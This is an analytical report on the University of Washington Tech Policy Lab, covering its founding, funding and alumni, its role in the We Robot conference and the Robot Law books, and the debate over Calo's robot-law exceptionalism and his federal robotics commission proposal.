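# The University of Washington Tech Policy Lab: its influence on AI law and the criticisms of its approach

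## What the Lab is, whom it trained and its part in founding robot law

The University of Washington Tech Policy Lab (the Lab) is a small research unit in Seattle where lawyers, computer scientists and information scientists study new technologies and advise the people who write rules for them. It opened in 2013. Its members have worked on many subjects, including augmented reality, cell-phone surveillance, DNA sequencing and farm automation. In AI law, the Lab is known mainly for its work on robots and for one of its directors, the law professor Ryan Calo. The Lab says it has influenced several laws and policies. Other legal scholars have disputed Calo's best-known thesis, and members of the Lab have taken a side in the debate over whether advanced AI could cause human extinction.

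Assessing the Tech Policy Lab's influence requires separating its work from that of the people in it. The difficulty of doing so is clearest in robot law, the legal scholarship on robots and AI systems that has developed since 2012 around the annual We Robot conference. In *Looking Back, Moving Forward* (2019), a report on the Lab's first years, the directors claimed that its research had "shaped emerging fields of inquiry", a claim that is easiest to check in robot law.

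### Founding, money and directors

Calo founded the Lab with Tadayoshi Kohno, a computer security researcher, and Batya Friedman, an information scientist. Friedman is a pioneer of value sensitive design, an approach that brings human values into every stage of designing a technology. Each founder came from a different one of the Lab's three home schools: law, computer science and engineering (now the Paul G. Allen School), and the Information School. The Lab's launch announcement listed online privacy, piracy, big data, access to public records and wearable technology as research subjects, but not robots (Tech Policy Lab, 2013).

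Microsoft gave the Lab its first funding, $1.7 million. Microsoft (2013) described this as a founding gift, and Xconomy's *Roundup*, a business-news column, reported that it came without conditions. Since its launch, the Lab has allowed companies and other private donors to give only unrestricted gifts, with no contract or promised results. The Lab's website now also lists the National Science Foundation, the City of Seattle, the chipmaker Qualcomm and several large foundations as funders.

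The rule stops a donor from commissioning a finding, but it can do little about the risk that researchers will go easy on a company they hope will give again. Microsoft has kept close ties with the Lab. It organized a 2020 privacy workshop with the Lab, and it employs two of the three former students the Lab profiled in its ten-year report. These ties are a reason to read the Lab's work on Microsoft's business with some care, but they are not evidence that the money influenced any particular result.

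The three founders ran the Lab together for a decade. Aylin Caliskan, who studies how machine-learning systems absorb human biases, became a co-director on January 1, 2024, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *Welcome Aylin Caliskan as new TPL co-director* (2024). Friedman planned to step back at the end of that summer.

In late 2026, Calo and Caliskan are the Lab's co-directors on campus, and Kohno apparently keeps the title too, although he has left the University of Washington. He took a chair in computer science at Georgetown University, starting on August 1, and a later Georgetown notice puts the move in 2025. Yet in a September 2026 news item about a study by a team from both universities, the Tech Policy Lab (2026) still called him "Co-Director", and that November its website still described him as a University of Washington professor. Alex Bolton, who holds a law degree from the University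 of Washington, is Executive Director.

### How the mixed teams work

The Lab has stayed small on purpose. Its motto is "small is beautiful", and in the year before its 2019 report it had 10 faculty members and 17 students. Friedman said in 2024 that the directors had their "hands in the dirt, so to speak", having chosen not to become administrators of a bigger group.

Its work on adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to fool a trained system, is a fair example of the method. Kohno, the doctoral student Ivan Evtimov, the postdoctoral researcher Earlence Fernandes and several other computer scientists showed that physical changes to an object could make image-recognition software misread it, so a driverless car might respond wrongly to an altered sign. One of the Lab's stop signs later went on display at the Science Museum in London. Calo and a law student, David O'Hair,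 then joined Kohno, Evtimov and Fernandes to write "Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?" (2018), on how anti-hacking law applies to this kind of attack. The lawyers needed the engineers to explain what the attack does to the machine, and the engineers had found a security problem that the law did not clearly cover.

Much of the mixing is less formal. Every week, 10 to 15 students meet, usually at the law school, to discuss three news articles that the Lab has picked.

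### We Robot

Accounts differ on who started We Robot. The University of Miami School of Law's conference history page, *We Robot*, credits only its own professor, A. Michael Froomkin. In net.wars' *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026), the technology writer Wendy Grossman names three founders: Froomkin, Calo and Ian Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa. Grossman's account is probably better, because she has written about all but one of the conferences and does not represent any of the universities.

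*Robot Law, book review*, from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, where Calo was once a director, describes Calo and Froomkin's motive. They thought robots in 2012 were roughly where the internet had been in 1988, and they wanted to find the legal conflicts early, before a small wrong decision could spread to billions of devices. Such conflicts include whether a police officer who questions a household robot is in effect searching a filing cabinet or interviewing a spouse, and whether a doctor who overrules a computer commits malpractice once computers diagnose better than doctors.

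Unusually, papers at We Robot are presented by a discussant instead of their authors. The organizers choose a scholar or practitioner to summarize and criticize each paper, and the authors reply. This takes about 15 minutes, and the rest of the session is for audience discussion. Papers are circulated beforehand, and in 2016 the organizers urged people to read as many as they could before the meeting. The conference still used this format in 2026, when it listed Calo as discussant for a paper by Brown University researchers on public, corporate and private ownership of robots.

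Grossman's summaries describe some of what came out of these sessions. The first conference dealt with what difference robots make. In 2016 Madeleine Clare Elish presented "moral crumple zones", her term for how a human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. By 2022 speakers were treating robots as "sociotechnical systems", meaning machines together with the people and institutions around them.

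In *Celebrating 10 Years* (2025), the fullest account of its work, the Tech Policy Lab wrote that "the Tech Policy Lab and UW" had sponsored the We Robot conference every year since 2012 and hosted it twice. The Lab hosted it in 2015, when Calo chaired the conference at the university's law school (Robohub, *#WeRobot 2015 on now in Seattle*, 2015), and co-hosted it with MIT and Boston University in 2022. We Robot originally met in April and the Lab opened in September 2013, so the claim of sponsorship since 2012 depends on counting UW's support for the first two conferences.

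Of the thirteen full We Robot conferences from 2012 to 2025, Miami hosted five, and Washington and Stanford hosted two each. The Lab says that one of its co-directors always sits on the steering committee. In April 2026 RAILS, a German association, hosted the first full European edition in Berlin. Calo and Froomkin were two of the 25 people on the programme committee. The field no longer seems to depend much on its founders, which is a credit to them, and this also leaves the Lab as one supporter among many.

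### The two books

The conference produced two collections of essays. Calo, Froomkin and Kerr edited the first, *Robot Law*, which Edward Elgar published in 2016. Most of its fourteen chapters grew out of the first four conferences. They cover liability, the social meaning of robots, policing and war, and their authors disagree about how much the law has to change. F. Patrick Hubbard argued that American liability rules already strike a fair balance and need no fundamental reform. Curtis Karnow, by contrast, argued that injury law depends on what a person could have foreseen, and that this test is hard to apply to a machine that learns its own rules of behaviour.

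In one of the endorsements printed by the publisher, Edward Elgar, robot law "establishes its place as a field" with this volume. Publishers choose their endorsements, so an outside review is better evidence. Sousa e Silva (2016), in a review also titled *Robot Law*, called the collection a very important contribution to a field still in its infancy, but "not the first of its kind". Sousa e Silva pointed to Ugo Pagallo's *The Laws of Robots* (2013) and a French treatise, *Droit des robots* (2015). European lawyers were evidently developing the same subject at about the same time, independently of the scholars in Seattle.

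Kristen Thomasen, who had written a chapter in the first volume, replaced Kerr as an editor for the second. Calo, Froomkin and Thomasen's *Robot law* (2025) has eleven chapters, including Elish's crumple-zone paper. It opens with an essay by Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk, who propose dropping the question of robot rights and discussing human welfare instead. Most of the contributors again came from We Robot, according to the University of Miami's *Professor A. Michael Froomkin edits second volume of Robot Law* (2025).

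The Lab's own contribution to the two books was editorial. Their tables of contents show that none of the directors, associates, students or alumni named in the Lab's ten-year report wrote any of the 25 chapters. Calo's ideas do appear in them, however. Sousa e Silva noted that Diana Marina Cooper's chapter on open-source robotics takes up Calo's suggestion of shielding makers of open robots from some lawsuits, much as the law shields internet service providers.

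### Citations

Other legal scholars cite Calo often, which is one outside measure of his standing. In Leiter Reports' *10 most cited Law & Technology faculty in the U.S., 2019-2023 (CORRECTED)* (2024), a ranking on a philosopher's blog, he ties for fourth place with Woodrow Hartzog of Boston University, at about 630 citations over five years. Danielle Citron of the University of Virginia leads with 1,330. The main list excludes scholars such as Jack Balkin of Yale (1,800) because less than about three-quarters of their citations are in the subject.

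The ranking is good evidence that American law professors read Calo. It is weaker evidence about robot law, because the category also includes privacy, cybersecurity and internet law, and Calo has written on privacy too. Hartzog, who ties with Calo, contributed to both *Robot Law* volumes without belonging to the Lab. Froomkin is not on the list, though he edited both books and at least co-founded the conference, so a citation count misses much of the work of building a field. The count also measures individual scholars rather than the Lab, but the Lab's fundraising sheet, *10 Years of Impact* (2025), lists Calo's fourth place among its leaders' credentials.

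### The people it trained

Training is the Lab's best chance to show an effect that is its own and not one professor's. Its ten-year report names 67 alumni. Twenty-four came from the law school, counting one who was also in the Information School, another 12 from the Information School, and 11 from the Allen School. The other 20 include four from communication, two from electrical engineering, three postdoctoral researchers, two former staff members, and others from subjects such as English and mathematics. Some were undergraduates.

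The Lab hasn't published enough information to count how many of its alumni became legal academics. Its list of some fifty organizations that alumni "have worked with" doesn't match them to names, and it includes the Federal Trade Commission and Virginia's law school twice each. The list includes six law firms and two courts, which suggests that a fair number of the law graduates went into practice. It also includes Amazon, Apple, Facebook and about a dozen universities.

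María P. Ángel is the clearest example of a legal academic trained at the Lab. She joined in December 2019 to run its events, worked as Calo's research assistant, and coordinated the editing of the second *Robot Law* volume. She earned her doctorate in law in 2024 and went to Yale as a fellow. In July 2026 she joined the University of Georgia School of Law as an assistant professor, to teach injury law, data privacy, and AI law and policy.

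Stephanie Ballard, who has a doctorate from the Information School, is a director in Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. She turns regulations into requirements for the company's engineering teams, including rules for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Katherine Pratt now does red teaming at Microsoft. As an electrical engineering student, she wrote her dissertation on attacks that extract private information from brain-computer interfaces, and Calo and Kohno sat on her committee. Calo also introduced her to the founder of TechCongress, a programme that placed her in Congress for six months as a technology policy staffer. Of the three, Pratt's career is the best argument for the Lab, because an engineering department alone probably would not have steered her toward policy.

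Others stayed closer to research. Inyoung Cheong, from the law school, wrote a 2024 article with Caliskan and Kohno on how American law should change in response to generative AI. Meg Young, of the Information School, worked on a study of Seattle's open-data programme and helped write the guide to Diverse Voices, the Lab's method of having panels from under-represented groups comment on a draft policy document. Peter Ney earned a doctorate in computer science and then became a postdoctoral researcher in the university's Security and Privacy Lab, according to his Tech Policy Lab biography.

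Several of these people had affiliations besides the Lab. Ángel was Calo's doctoral student, and Kohno's personal page lists at least one Lab alumna among former students and postdocs. The Lab may well have changed what they worked on, but crediting it with all of their training would be generous.

### Separating the Lab from Calo

The Lab's publications have the same problem. Its ten-year report includes as the Lab's own research two papers that Calo wrote alone: a 2014 proposal for a federal robotics commission, published by the Brookings Institution, and a 2015 article on robots and internet law in the *California Law Review*. The Lab's white paper on augmented reality, by contrast, has nine authors from across the Lab's home schools. Readers may not notice the difference, because the report repeatedly credits "a Co-Director" without naming the person.

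The Lab can also be loose about dates. Its honours include an award to "a Lab team" for lasting work on how companies track people across the web, but the team published that work in 2012, a year before the Lab opened.

Some of this comes from the Lab's design. Its three professors chose to do the research themselves instead of managing a larger staff, so their work belongs both to them and to the Lab, and most university labs would have trouble separating the two. Ángel has said that the Lab supported her financially. While there, she did research for Calo, helped to prepare his written Senate testimony on the use of data against the coronavirus, and kept the second *Robot Law* volume moving, so the Lab also helped to pay for some of the work that now carries Calo's name.

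That support is easiest to see from 2019 onward, when robot law already had its conference and its first book. The strongest evidence that the Lab itself helped form the field is the 2015 conference in Seattle. Most of the other evidence from those early years concerns the work of Calo, Froomkin and Kerr as individuals.

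## Does robotics need its own legal approach?

Calo's best-known thesis is that robots differ enough from earlier machines to need their own legal treatment. Lawyers call this view legal exceptionalism. A technology is exceptional in this sense if it calls for systematic changes in law or legal institutions. Calo defended a moderate version in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015). A scholar who admired the article wrote the most important reply within months.

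### The analogy with the internet

Calo started from cyberlaw, the study of how law applies to the internet, which American law professors began in the 1990s. In his account, three qualities of the internet produced the field's main disputes. The internet connects people cheaply at any distance (connection), lets them make and share things in common online spaces (collaboration), and gives whoever runs the software unusual power over what users can do (control). Connection, for instance, unsettled the rules on jurisdiction. A federal court had to decide whether Pennsylvania could hear a trademark suit against a California company because people in Pennsylvania could use its website.

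Calo used the term "essential qualities" for the features that distinguish a technology from earlier ones and from its own components. If the internet's qualities shaped cyberlaw, a technology with different qualities should produce different disputes. He defined a robot as a machine that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts on the world. He identified its three distinctive qualities as embodiment, emergence and social valence.

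Embodiment is the capacity to act physically, so software that anyone can write, copy and change can cause physical injury. Emergence is useful behaviour that nobody fully predicted. Calo preferred this word to "autonomy", which suggests that a robot makes decisions as a person does. Social valence is people's tendency to react to robots as if they were alive. For example, one soldier in Iraq ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a damaged robot.

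### A cleaning robot and tort law

One of Calo's examples is a cleaning robot that hurts someone in a way nobody expected. With some details added, this example shows how each quality affects tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. Suppose a family's robot learns that it finishes sooner if it first drags the hall rug to the top of the stairs. Nobody programmed it to do this. A visitor slips on the rug and breaks a hip.

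Embodiment matters because robots can cause physical injury. When software loses data, American courts often refuse compensation under the economic loss doctrine, which limits claims for purely financial harm. Calo remarked that hardly anyone would think of suing Microsoft because Word froze and destroyed a manuscript. The doctrine does not cover physical injuries, so robot makers lose a protection that software companies have enjoyed. Injured people face a difficulty too, because strict product liability, which lets them recover damages without proving carelessness, generally applies only to tangible products. If the fault lies in code that the robot's owner downloaded from another company, a court might decide that the code is not a product.

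Emergence makes foreseeability harder to prove. The visitor has to show that the defendant could have foreseen this sort of harm, and Calo noted that this is necessary even under strict liability. A company that sells a robot for its ability to find its own solutions may truthfully reply that it did not foresee the one that caused the harm.

Under an old tort doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), courts can infer negligence from the nature of an accident. In the classic case, a barrel rolled out of a warehouse window and hit someone, who did not have to prove that the warehouse owner had been negligent. But the doctrine applies only if the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Here the manufacturer, several programmers and the family all had some control, and perhaps none had enough for the doctrine to apply.

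For social valence, suppose the robot itself starts to slide down the stairs and the family's son is hurt lunging to catch it. Courts compensate people hurt while rescuing another person, but not people hurt while rescuing their possessions, which include pets. Calo asked whether this distinction still makes sense if people form deep and predictable attachments to machines. This is the weakest of his three cases, because people are at least as attached to their pets, and courts have refused pet owners' claims without a new body of law.

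### The test for exceptionalism

Calo did not think a few hard cases make a technology exceptional. He took a position between two older views in cyberlaw. Some early scholars had held that no existing legal system could govern the internet. At the other extreme, the judge Frank Easterbrook compared internet law to "the law of the horse." He argued that a course on the many lawsuits involving horses would miss the general principles of contract and injury law that decide them.

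Under Calo's test, a technology is exceptional when its spread requires systematic legal change "in order to reproduce, or if necessary displace, an existing balance of values". The railway would probably pass, because railway accidents helped turn negligence, an idea courts already knew, into a general standard of liability. Radio would pass too, because Congress created a commission to manage it.

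Calo suggested several possible legal changes for robots. Courts might come to recognize a category halfway between person and thing. Legislatures might create a minor offence of deploying a machine that is capable of a specific harm and then causes it. Where no one could have foreseen the harm, tort law might turn to managing risk, as financial and environmental regulators do. He also argued for a federal robotics agency.

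In 2014 the legal scholar John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, set out Calo's argument in numbered premises and was inclined to accept it. He noticed that in most of Calo's examples, someone is hurt and nobody is liable. He added the problem of a "retribution gap", in which people look for someone to blame and find nobody who deserves it.

The word "systematic" is hard to apply because Calo did not say how many doctrines have to change, or by how much. His examples were all changes that courts and legislatures might make. He made a good case that robots would raise related problems in several areas of law at once, but judges may still be able to deal with them one at a time, as they do with most new machines.

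Calo also drew a conclusion for law schools, though he seems to have changed his mind about it. In 2014, the novelist and technology activist Cory Doctorow discussed a draft of the article in Boing Boing's *Robots and the law*. The draft was titled "Robotics and the New Cyberlaw", and Calo wrote in its abstract that cyberlaw "can and should evolve" to deal with robots. In the published article, he wanted a separate field that would keep cyberlaw's attention to metaphor and its practice of bringing lawyers and engineers together, much of which We Robot was already doing.

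### Balkin's reply

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, replied in the same law review's online companion. In *The Path of Robotics Law* (Balkin, 2015), he called Calo's account "just terrific" and expected it to be the starting point for much future research, but he rejected its central idea.

Balkin argued that technologies have no essential qualities apart from how people use them, and that people keep finding new uses. In the mid-1980s, someone might have said that the essence of a mobile phone was making calls away from home, but by 2015 this was no longer the main thing people did with one. In 1991 the internet seemed to be about crossing borders and speaking anonymously. By 1999 people worried more about filtering and surveillance, and some years later they were most struck by how easily it let large groups organize. Calo's list of the internet's qualities therefore reflected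 two decades of change.

This is a serious problem for Calo's method, which he meant lawyers to use in advance. If lawyers can identify a technology's essential qualities only in hindsight, those qualities do little to help them predict what the law of robots will be about.

Balkin thought lawyers should ask instead what a technology makes newly noticeable, and why they care. Computers have always been physical objects, and a dropped laptop can break a toe. Physical harm by robots stands out because judges had already limited claims for the economic losses that software causes, and Congress had given online companies immunity for much of what their users do. The cleaning robot supports his view. Its maker can face liability where the economic loss doctrine no longer applies, and a country with a different rule on lost data would see less difference between software and robots.

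Balkin admitted that emergence seems more essential, but argued that here too, lawyers single out self-learning systems only because the law has no easy answer to the injuries they cause. He attributed the unpredictability both to clever algorithms and to the way robots are programmed, since many people write the software, others modify it, and updates keep arriving over the internet. He expected companies to exploit the confusion by claiming the benefits of whatever their systems created and pleading unpredictability when the same systems did damage.

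Instead of social valence, he proposed the "substitution effect", in which people put robots and AI systems in the place of humans or animals for certain purposes but reserve the right to treat them as objects for other purposes. The concept covers both a soldier who mourns a robot and a government that sends robots to war to avoid soldiers' deaths. It is the better concept for lawyers because it draws attention to the people who chose to make the substitution.

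The two men disagreed less about the cases than about how to explain them. Neither wanted to treat robots as responsible persons, and both thought that emergence would cause problems for courts. Later scholars have cited the two together, as Kaminski (2023) does in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, quoting both in a single footnote.

### Robots, computers and language models

Balkin also declined to separate robots sharply from AI systems without bodies, because he expected the boundary to blur. Doctorow had doubted that there was a boundary at all. He wrote in Boing Boing that he was not convinced a robot was anything more than "a computer in a special case". On this view, a rule about what robots must not do is a rule about which programs computers may run. He thought many of the problems Calo had found were simply problems with cyberlaw, much of which industry lobbyists had shaped.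 He returned to the subject that April in a *Guardian* column, and in *why i dont believe in robots* (2014), a post on his own site, Craphound, he called the code and configuration running on a robot the most important fact about it.

Calo's article contains a fair answer to this. The internet is also made of older parts, such as wires and processors, yet it raised new legal questions because of what people could do with it. Similarly, a robot can pose a new problem for a court even if an engineer sees it as an ordinary computer. But this answer depends on how people use the technology and on existing law, as Balkin's own argument does.

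Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, are a good test of the thesis. They produce text and have no bodies, and Calo's definition of a robot excludes them because he held that a technology does not act merely by providing information in an intelligible form. Yet the companies that train these models cannot predict everything they will write, and users easily come to treat them as someone to talk to, so the models have emergence and social valence without embodiment. Balkin had seen how this could happen, observing that people have linked humanity with speech far more than with movement.

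Calo had seen some of this too. He discussed a Twitter account that inserted the names of Fox News presenters into film reviews, producing sentences that might have been defamatory if a person had written them. But he thought the most acute problems would come from systems that were both emergent and embodied. He also wrote that he saw little reason to be confident that AI would approximate human intelligence in the foreseeable future, a view that is much less convincing now.

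A chatbot can do serious harm without a body, for example by defaming someone. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online companies from liability for information that someone else provides, but it is doubtful whether a sentence written by a company's own model counts as someone else's. Calo had expected this protection to break down because robots can cause physical injury, but a false statement about a named person may be enough.

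His definition was somewhat flexible. He imagined a room with a projected human figure that talks to visitors and can order takeaway food on credit, and said that only "a somewhat arbitrary purism" would deny that it acts on the world. A language model with access to a user's payment account is much the same. But then whether a system acts depends largely on what people have connected it to, and it is hard to call a quality essential if changing a software permission can add or remove it.

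Part of the thesis still holds. Emergence and social valence still raise real difficulties, which are a reason to study AI systems together. Embodiment makes some of these difficulties worse, but it no longer seems to make robotics a separate field.

### Is exceptionalism the right question?

Other critics have attacked exceptionalism itself. Meg Leta Jones's *Does Technology Drive Law?* (a 2017 working paper, published in a law journal in 2018) treated it as a form of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops on its own and society follows. Jones built directly on Balkin and looked for evidence in history. She reasoned that if a technology's qualities drove legal change, the same technology should lead to similar changes wherever it arrives.

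Drones did not need their own legal approach. Three US states imposed moratoriums, and the federal aviation regulator kept commercial drones out of the air until it had written rules. Britain's privacy regulator added drones to its existing code for security cameras. Germany dealt with drone privacy under its existing laws on data and on the use of people's images. Jones found the same variety of legal responses to cameras and computers, and concluded that no technology has ever been exceptional.

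Her evidence weakens some of Calo's wording more than his test. The drone comparison counts against his claim that essential qualities "drive" legal debate. But the test measures a technology against existing law, so a drone could require systematic change in America and very little in Germany. Robots would then be exceptional only for a particular legal system at a particular time, and Calo could not call them exceptional as such.

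Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard make the more practical objection that if scholars must first show that their technology is special, they work in separate groups and keep solving the same problems. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) proposes starting from the kind of legal uncertainty a technology creates. Lawyers may not know whether or how an existing rule applies, whether the rule still achieves its purpose, or which institution should decide. The cleaning robot raises all of these questions, and lawyers can address them without deciding whether robots are exceptional. They would ask whether the robot's software is a product, whether a foreseeability rule that leaves the visitor without compensation achieves its purpose, and whether courts or a regulator should fix the rule.

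Crootof and Ard said they disagreed with Calo on this, but they credited his application of cyberlaw's lessons to robots as an inspiration for their own project. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, welcomed their article as a move away from efforts to justify exceptionalism.

Gregory Dickinson (2026) is much more hostile to new law. In *Law Proofing the Future*, published in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation* in January, he argues that it is "the future that needs protection from the law". He thinks new technologies from the printing press to ChatGPT have inspired wonder, then fear, then legislation, which protects established companies, discourages experimentation and replaces old principles with brittle, specialized rules. He thinks legal change should be rare, modest and general.

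Calo himself gave an example of a brittle rule in a 2025 interview with Justin Hendrix, *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*. Nevada, he said, wrote a pioneering driverless-car law around Google's prototype, covering any car in which a computer did what a driver would ordinarily do. Luxury carmakers then pointed out that this seemed to include cars with self-parking or adaptive cruise control, and Nevada had to start again.

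Still, Dickinson's pattern does not fit every case. Section 230 is a law about one technology, and Calo credits such protections with promoting innovation online. General principles also do little to help the visitor with the broken hip, because the principle that fails there, foreseeability, is a general one. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026), a paper from November, takes the more moderate position that many existing laws can apply to AI products, although questions such as the legal accountability of AI systems may be unprecedented.

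### Calo's later method

Calo now sounds less like an exceptionalist. He told Hendrix in October 2025 that if he embraces any exceptionalism about technology, "it is the perception of its difference and not its actual difference". But he was comparing technology in general with other social forces, such as religion and race, whereas in 2015 he had compared robots with earlier technologies, so he could consistently hold both views.

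His book *Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach* (2025) is better evidence of his position. It offers a four-step method for analysing any technology. Wu (2026), in a *Book review* for the journal SCRIPTed, summarizes the steps as definition, envisioning, analysis and intervention.

The analyst first defines the subject by its essential attributes and what distinguishes it from other technologies. Calo's example in the interview was augmented reality, which could mean the game *Pokémon Go*, the head-up display in a fighter jet or the ghosts in a theme-park ride. The analyst then works out how the technology could change people's lives, including the lives of people who never use it. The analyst does the legal analysis only after this, and must state a normative baseline for it, such as restoring the situation before the technology arrived. Last, the analyst chooses a response and defends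 it against the alternatives, including doing nothing. Calo intends these steps as preparation for writing an article or advising a senator, not as an outline for the text.

The reviews have been favourable. Lavrenteva (2025), in the *European Journal of Law and Technology*, said the book provides a systematic method that the field had long lacked. She also found that it relies largely on affordances, meaning what a technology enables people to do, and makes less use of feminist theory and political economy. Daniel Gervais, in Jotwell in May 2026, thought readers might want more about power and inequality. Jotwell calls itself "The Journal of Things We Like (Lots)", so its praise is weaker evidence than its reservations. Wu suggested two alternative methods. One is to start from existing laws and ask what lawmakers understood the technology to be. The other is to keep several competing definitions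 without choosing between them. None of the three reviewers mentions Balkin, although Wu's alternatives come close to his concerns.

Calo has conceded a good deal to Balkin. In a passage that Gervais quotes, he describes technology as "a contingent bundle of affordances, rather than a stable construct", a view close to Balkin's. He warns lawmakers not to assume that a technology can only take the form of the product in front of them. He also puts less weight on physical contact than he once did, proposing that tort law recognize harm from digital images that alter what a person sees. A footnote to the 2015 article contains a small early example, in which a colleague broke his phone because an advertisement had sent a virtual spider across the screen.

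But the first step still relies on essential attributes, which Calo described to Hendrix in almost the same words as in 2015, as what separates a technology from "previous and constituent technologies". The second step largely addresses Balkin's point that uses change. His other point, that existing law determines which features seem important, is harder to accommodate because the analyst defines the technology two steps before turning to the law. A careful analyst could go back and revise the definition, but someone working quickly on robots in 2015 would have written down "embodiment" and might never have asked whether the economic loss doctrine had made it seem important.

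## Four claims of policy influence, checked against the record

In the Tech Policy Lab's ten-year report, the directors wrote that they had "influenced laws and policy". Their examples range from Senate testimony to a change in a California bill.

These examples differ in strength. Being consulted is the weakest kind of influence, because officials can ask for advice and then ignore it. Being cited in an official document is a little stronger, since somebody in government found the work worth mentioning. Changing a text is stronger still, but showing this requires the drafts from before and after, and some reason to credit the work with the difference. Causing a decision is the hardest to establish, because one must show that officials would have decided otherwise without the work.

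### The Federal Robotics Commission

The proposal for a federal robotics commission began with complaints from Toyota customers that their cars had sped up unexpectedly. The federal road-safety agency found that floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal, but some experts also suspected the software. The agency had nobody who could check it, so it turned to NASA, whose engineers cleared the software in February 2011. Calo (2014) argued in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, a Brookings Institution paper, that the government could not keep calling in NASA whenever people suspected a machine's software.

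Calo thought other agencies had similar trouble. The Federal Aviation Administration knew about safety and at first tried to avoid the privacy questions drones raised. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had spent ten years studying radios that choose their own frequencies and was still taking comments. Some people thought the Food and Drug Administration had approved surgical robots too quickly by treating robotic surgery like ordinary keyhole surgery. When one agency learned something, the others often didn't hear about it.

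In what he called a thought experiment, Calo proposed a small standalone agency where a handful of engineers would work with experts in law and policy. It would fund basic research, advise other agencies and lawmakers, bring industry and academics together, and file briefs in court cases about complex machines. He wanted a "repository of expertise" that would not make rules about robots, "at least not in any initial incarnation", and he thought general enforcement powers would be highly undesirable so early.

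He also considered leaving the job to existing bodies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or Congress's research service. He conceded that this could work in theory, but he thought it would be awkward for an institution that sets standards, or advises only Congress, to start advising everyone. And if robotics became as important as cars or railways, he wanted "the kernel of an agency" already in place that could eventually regulate it.

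### Thierer, *Reason* and Calo's answer

Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, replied that same month. *Problems with Precautionary Principle-Minded Tech Regulation & a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), his post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, partly attacks precaution, the idea that developers should have to prove a technology harmless before they can use it. He directed most of that attack at another writer, John Frank Weaver, who wanted Congress to legislate on AI "early and often". The attack hardly applies to Calo, who had rejected precautionary rules himself.

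Thierer's doubts about the commission's future powers are more serious. He pointed to the phrase "initial incarnation" and said that very few advisory agencies had remained only advisory. *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, a short response in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, made the same point, predicting that commissioners would seek bigger budgets and more power. Calo's remark about a "kernel" supports these doubts, since he did expect regulation to come eventually. But he said so openly, so Thierer was unfair to call the proposal "a bit disingenuous".

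The commission's proposed role may have grown beyond giving advice. Stanford CIS's *Robotics experts tell Congress the U.S. is in danger* reproduces a press report in which the commission would also review computer systems to make sure they were working within the law. This is the journalist's paraphrase, and in the same report Calo called it premature to write rules for AI.

The critics also warned of capture, in which an industry comes to control the agency that oversees it. Thierer's examples were the FCC and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which helped airlines run a cartel until Carter-era reformers got rid of it. *Regulatory Robophobia*, an article in Reason by one of his Mercatus colleagues, added the Interstate Commerce Commission, created in 1887 and soon captured by the railways. It also quoted an aviation official who said that aerial photographers and others would ask his agency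 to investigate unapproved drone operators who were taking their business.

Most of these agencies could keep competitors out of a market. An advisory body has less to offer a company, which weakens the comparison. But Calo's commission would also have directed research money, and robot makers would have wanted a say in where it went.

Thierer also challenged Calo on competitiveness. Calo had warned that countries with better legal preparation could "leapfrog" the United States. Thierer asked whether America had needed a Federal Steam Agency, and pointed out that the internet industry had grown up under the Clinton administration's deliberately light policy. Thierer's argument was stronger here, since Calo gave little evidence for his warning. Thierer's claim that courts could simply adapt product liability law was less convincing, because emergence makes it hard to decide whether a harm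 was foreseeable.

Calo had answered some of this in advance. He wrote that whether agencies govern well is an old question that "has little to do with robotics". He added that regulation can help innovators, which is presumably why Google lobbied Nevada for a driverless-car law. In Truthdig's *Time for a Federal Robotics Agency*, he said the government should mostly "get out of the way" for now, but that the law would deal with robots sooner or later and might as well do it competently. That is a fair reply to people who want no law at all. He also acknowledged the danger of regulatory capture, but the paper proposes no safeguard against it.

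### What Congress created

The Tech Policy Lab says in its report that Calo's paper "introduces the idea of creating a federal advisory committee for AI". It then mentions a January 2018 roundtable, at an unnamed policy centre, on a proposal for a federal AI office or commission. After that, it lists the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and the National AI Advisory Committee, which launched in 2022. The Lab never quite says that the paper led to the committee, but readers will probably infer that it did.

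The description of the paper is wrong, because Calo proposed an agency with its own expert staff, which is much more than an advisory committee. Under the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* section, the Secretary of Commerce appoints members from universities, companies, non-profit groups and federal laboratories. They advise the President and the office that runs the AI initiative on thirteen subjects, including competitiveness, the workforce and legal accountability, and must report at least once every three years. The section gives the committee no engineers, research funds or role in court cases, so a road-safety agency that suspected a fault in a car would still have to ask NASA for help.

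The committee looks more like the advisory committee that an earlier bill, the FUTURE of AI Act, would have set up under the Department of Commerce. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington State and four colleagues introduced that bill in December 2017. In the announcement from Cantwell's office, Calo, identified as the Lab's co-director, called the bill "very thoughtful and timely". The announcement does not mention his 2014 paper. According to Axios' *A draft proposal would push government to reckon with AI*, he had also commented on a draft to a reporter, but said only that federal law lacked a definition of AI and Nevada law had one.

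Even the link between Cantwell's bill and the final Act is uncertain. She and two other senators reintroduced the bill in 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. But the Act that passed came from the House, where the Science Committee led the work, according to its *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The Act became law in January 2021 as part of a large defence bill.

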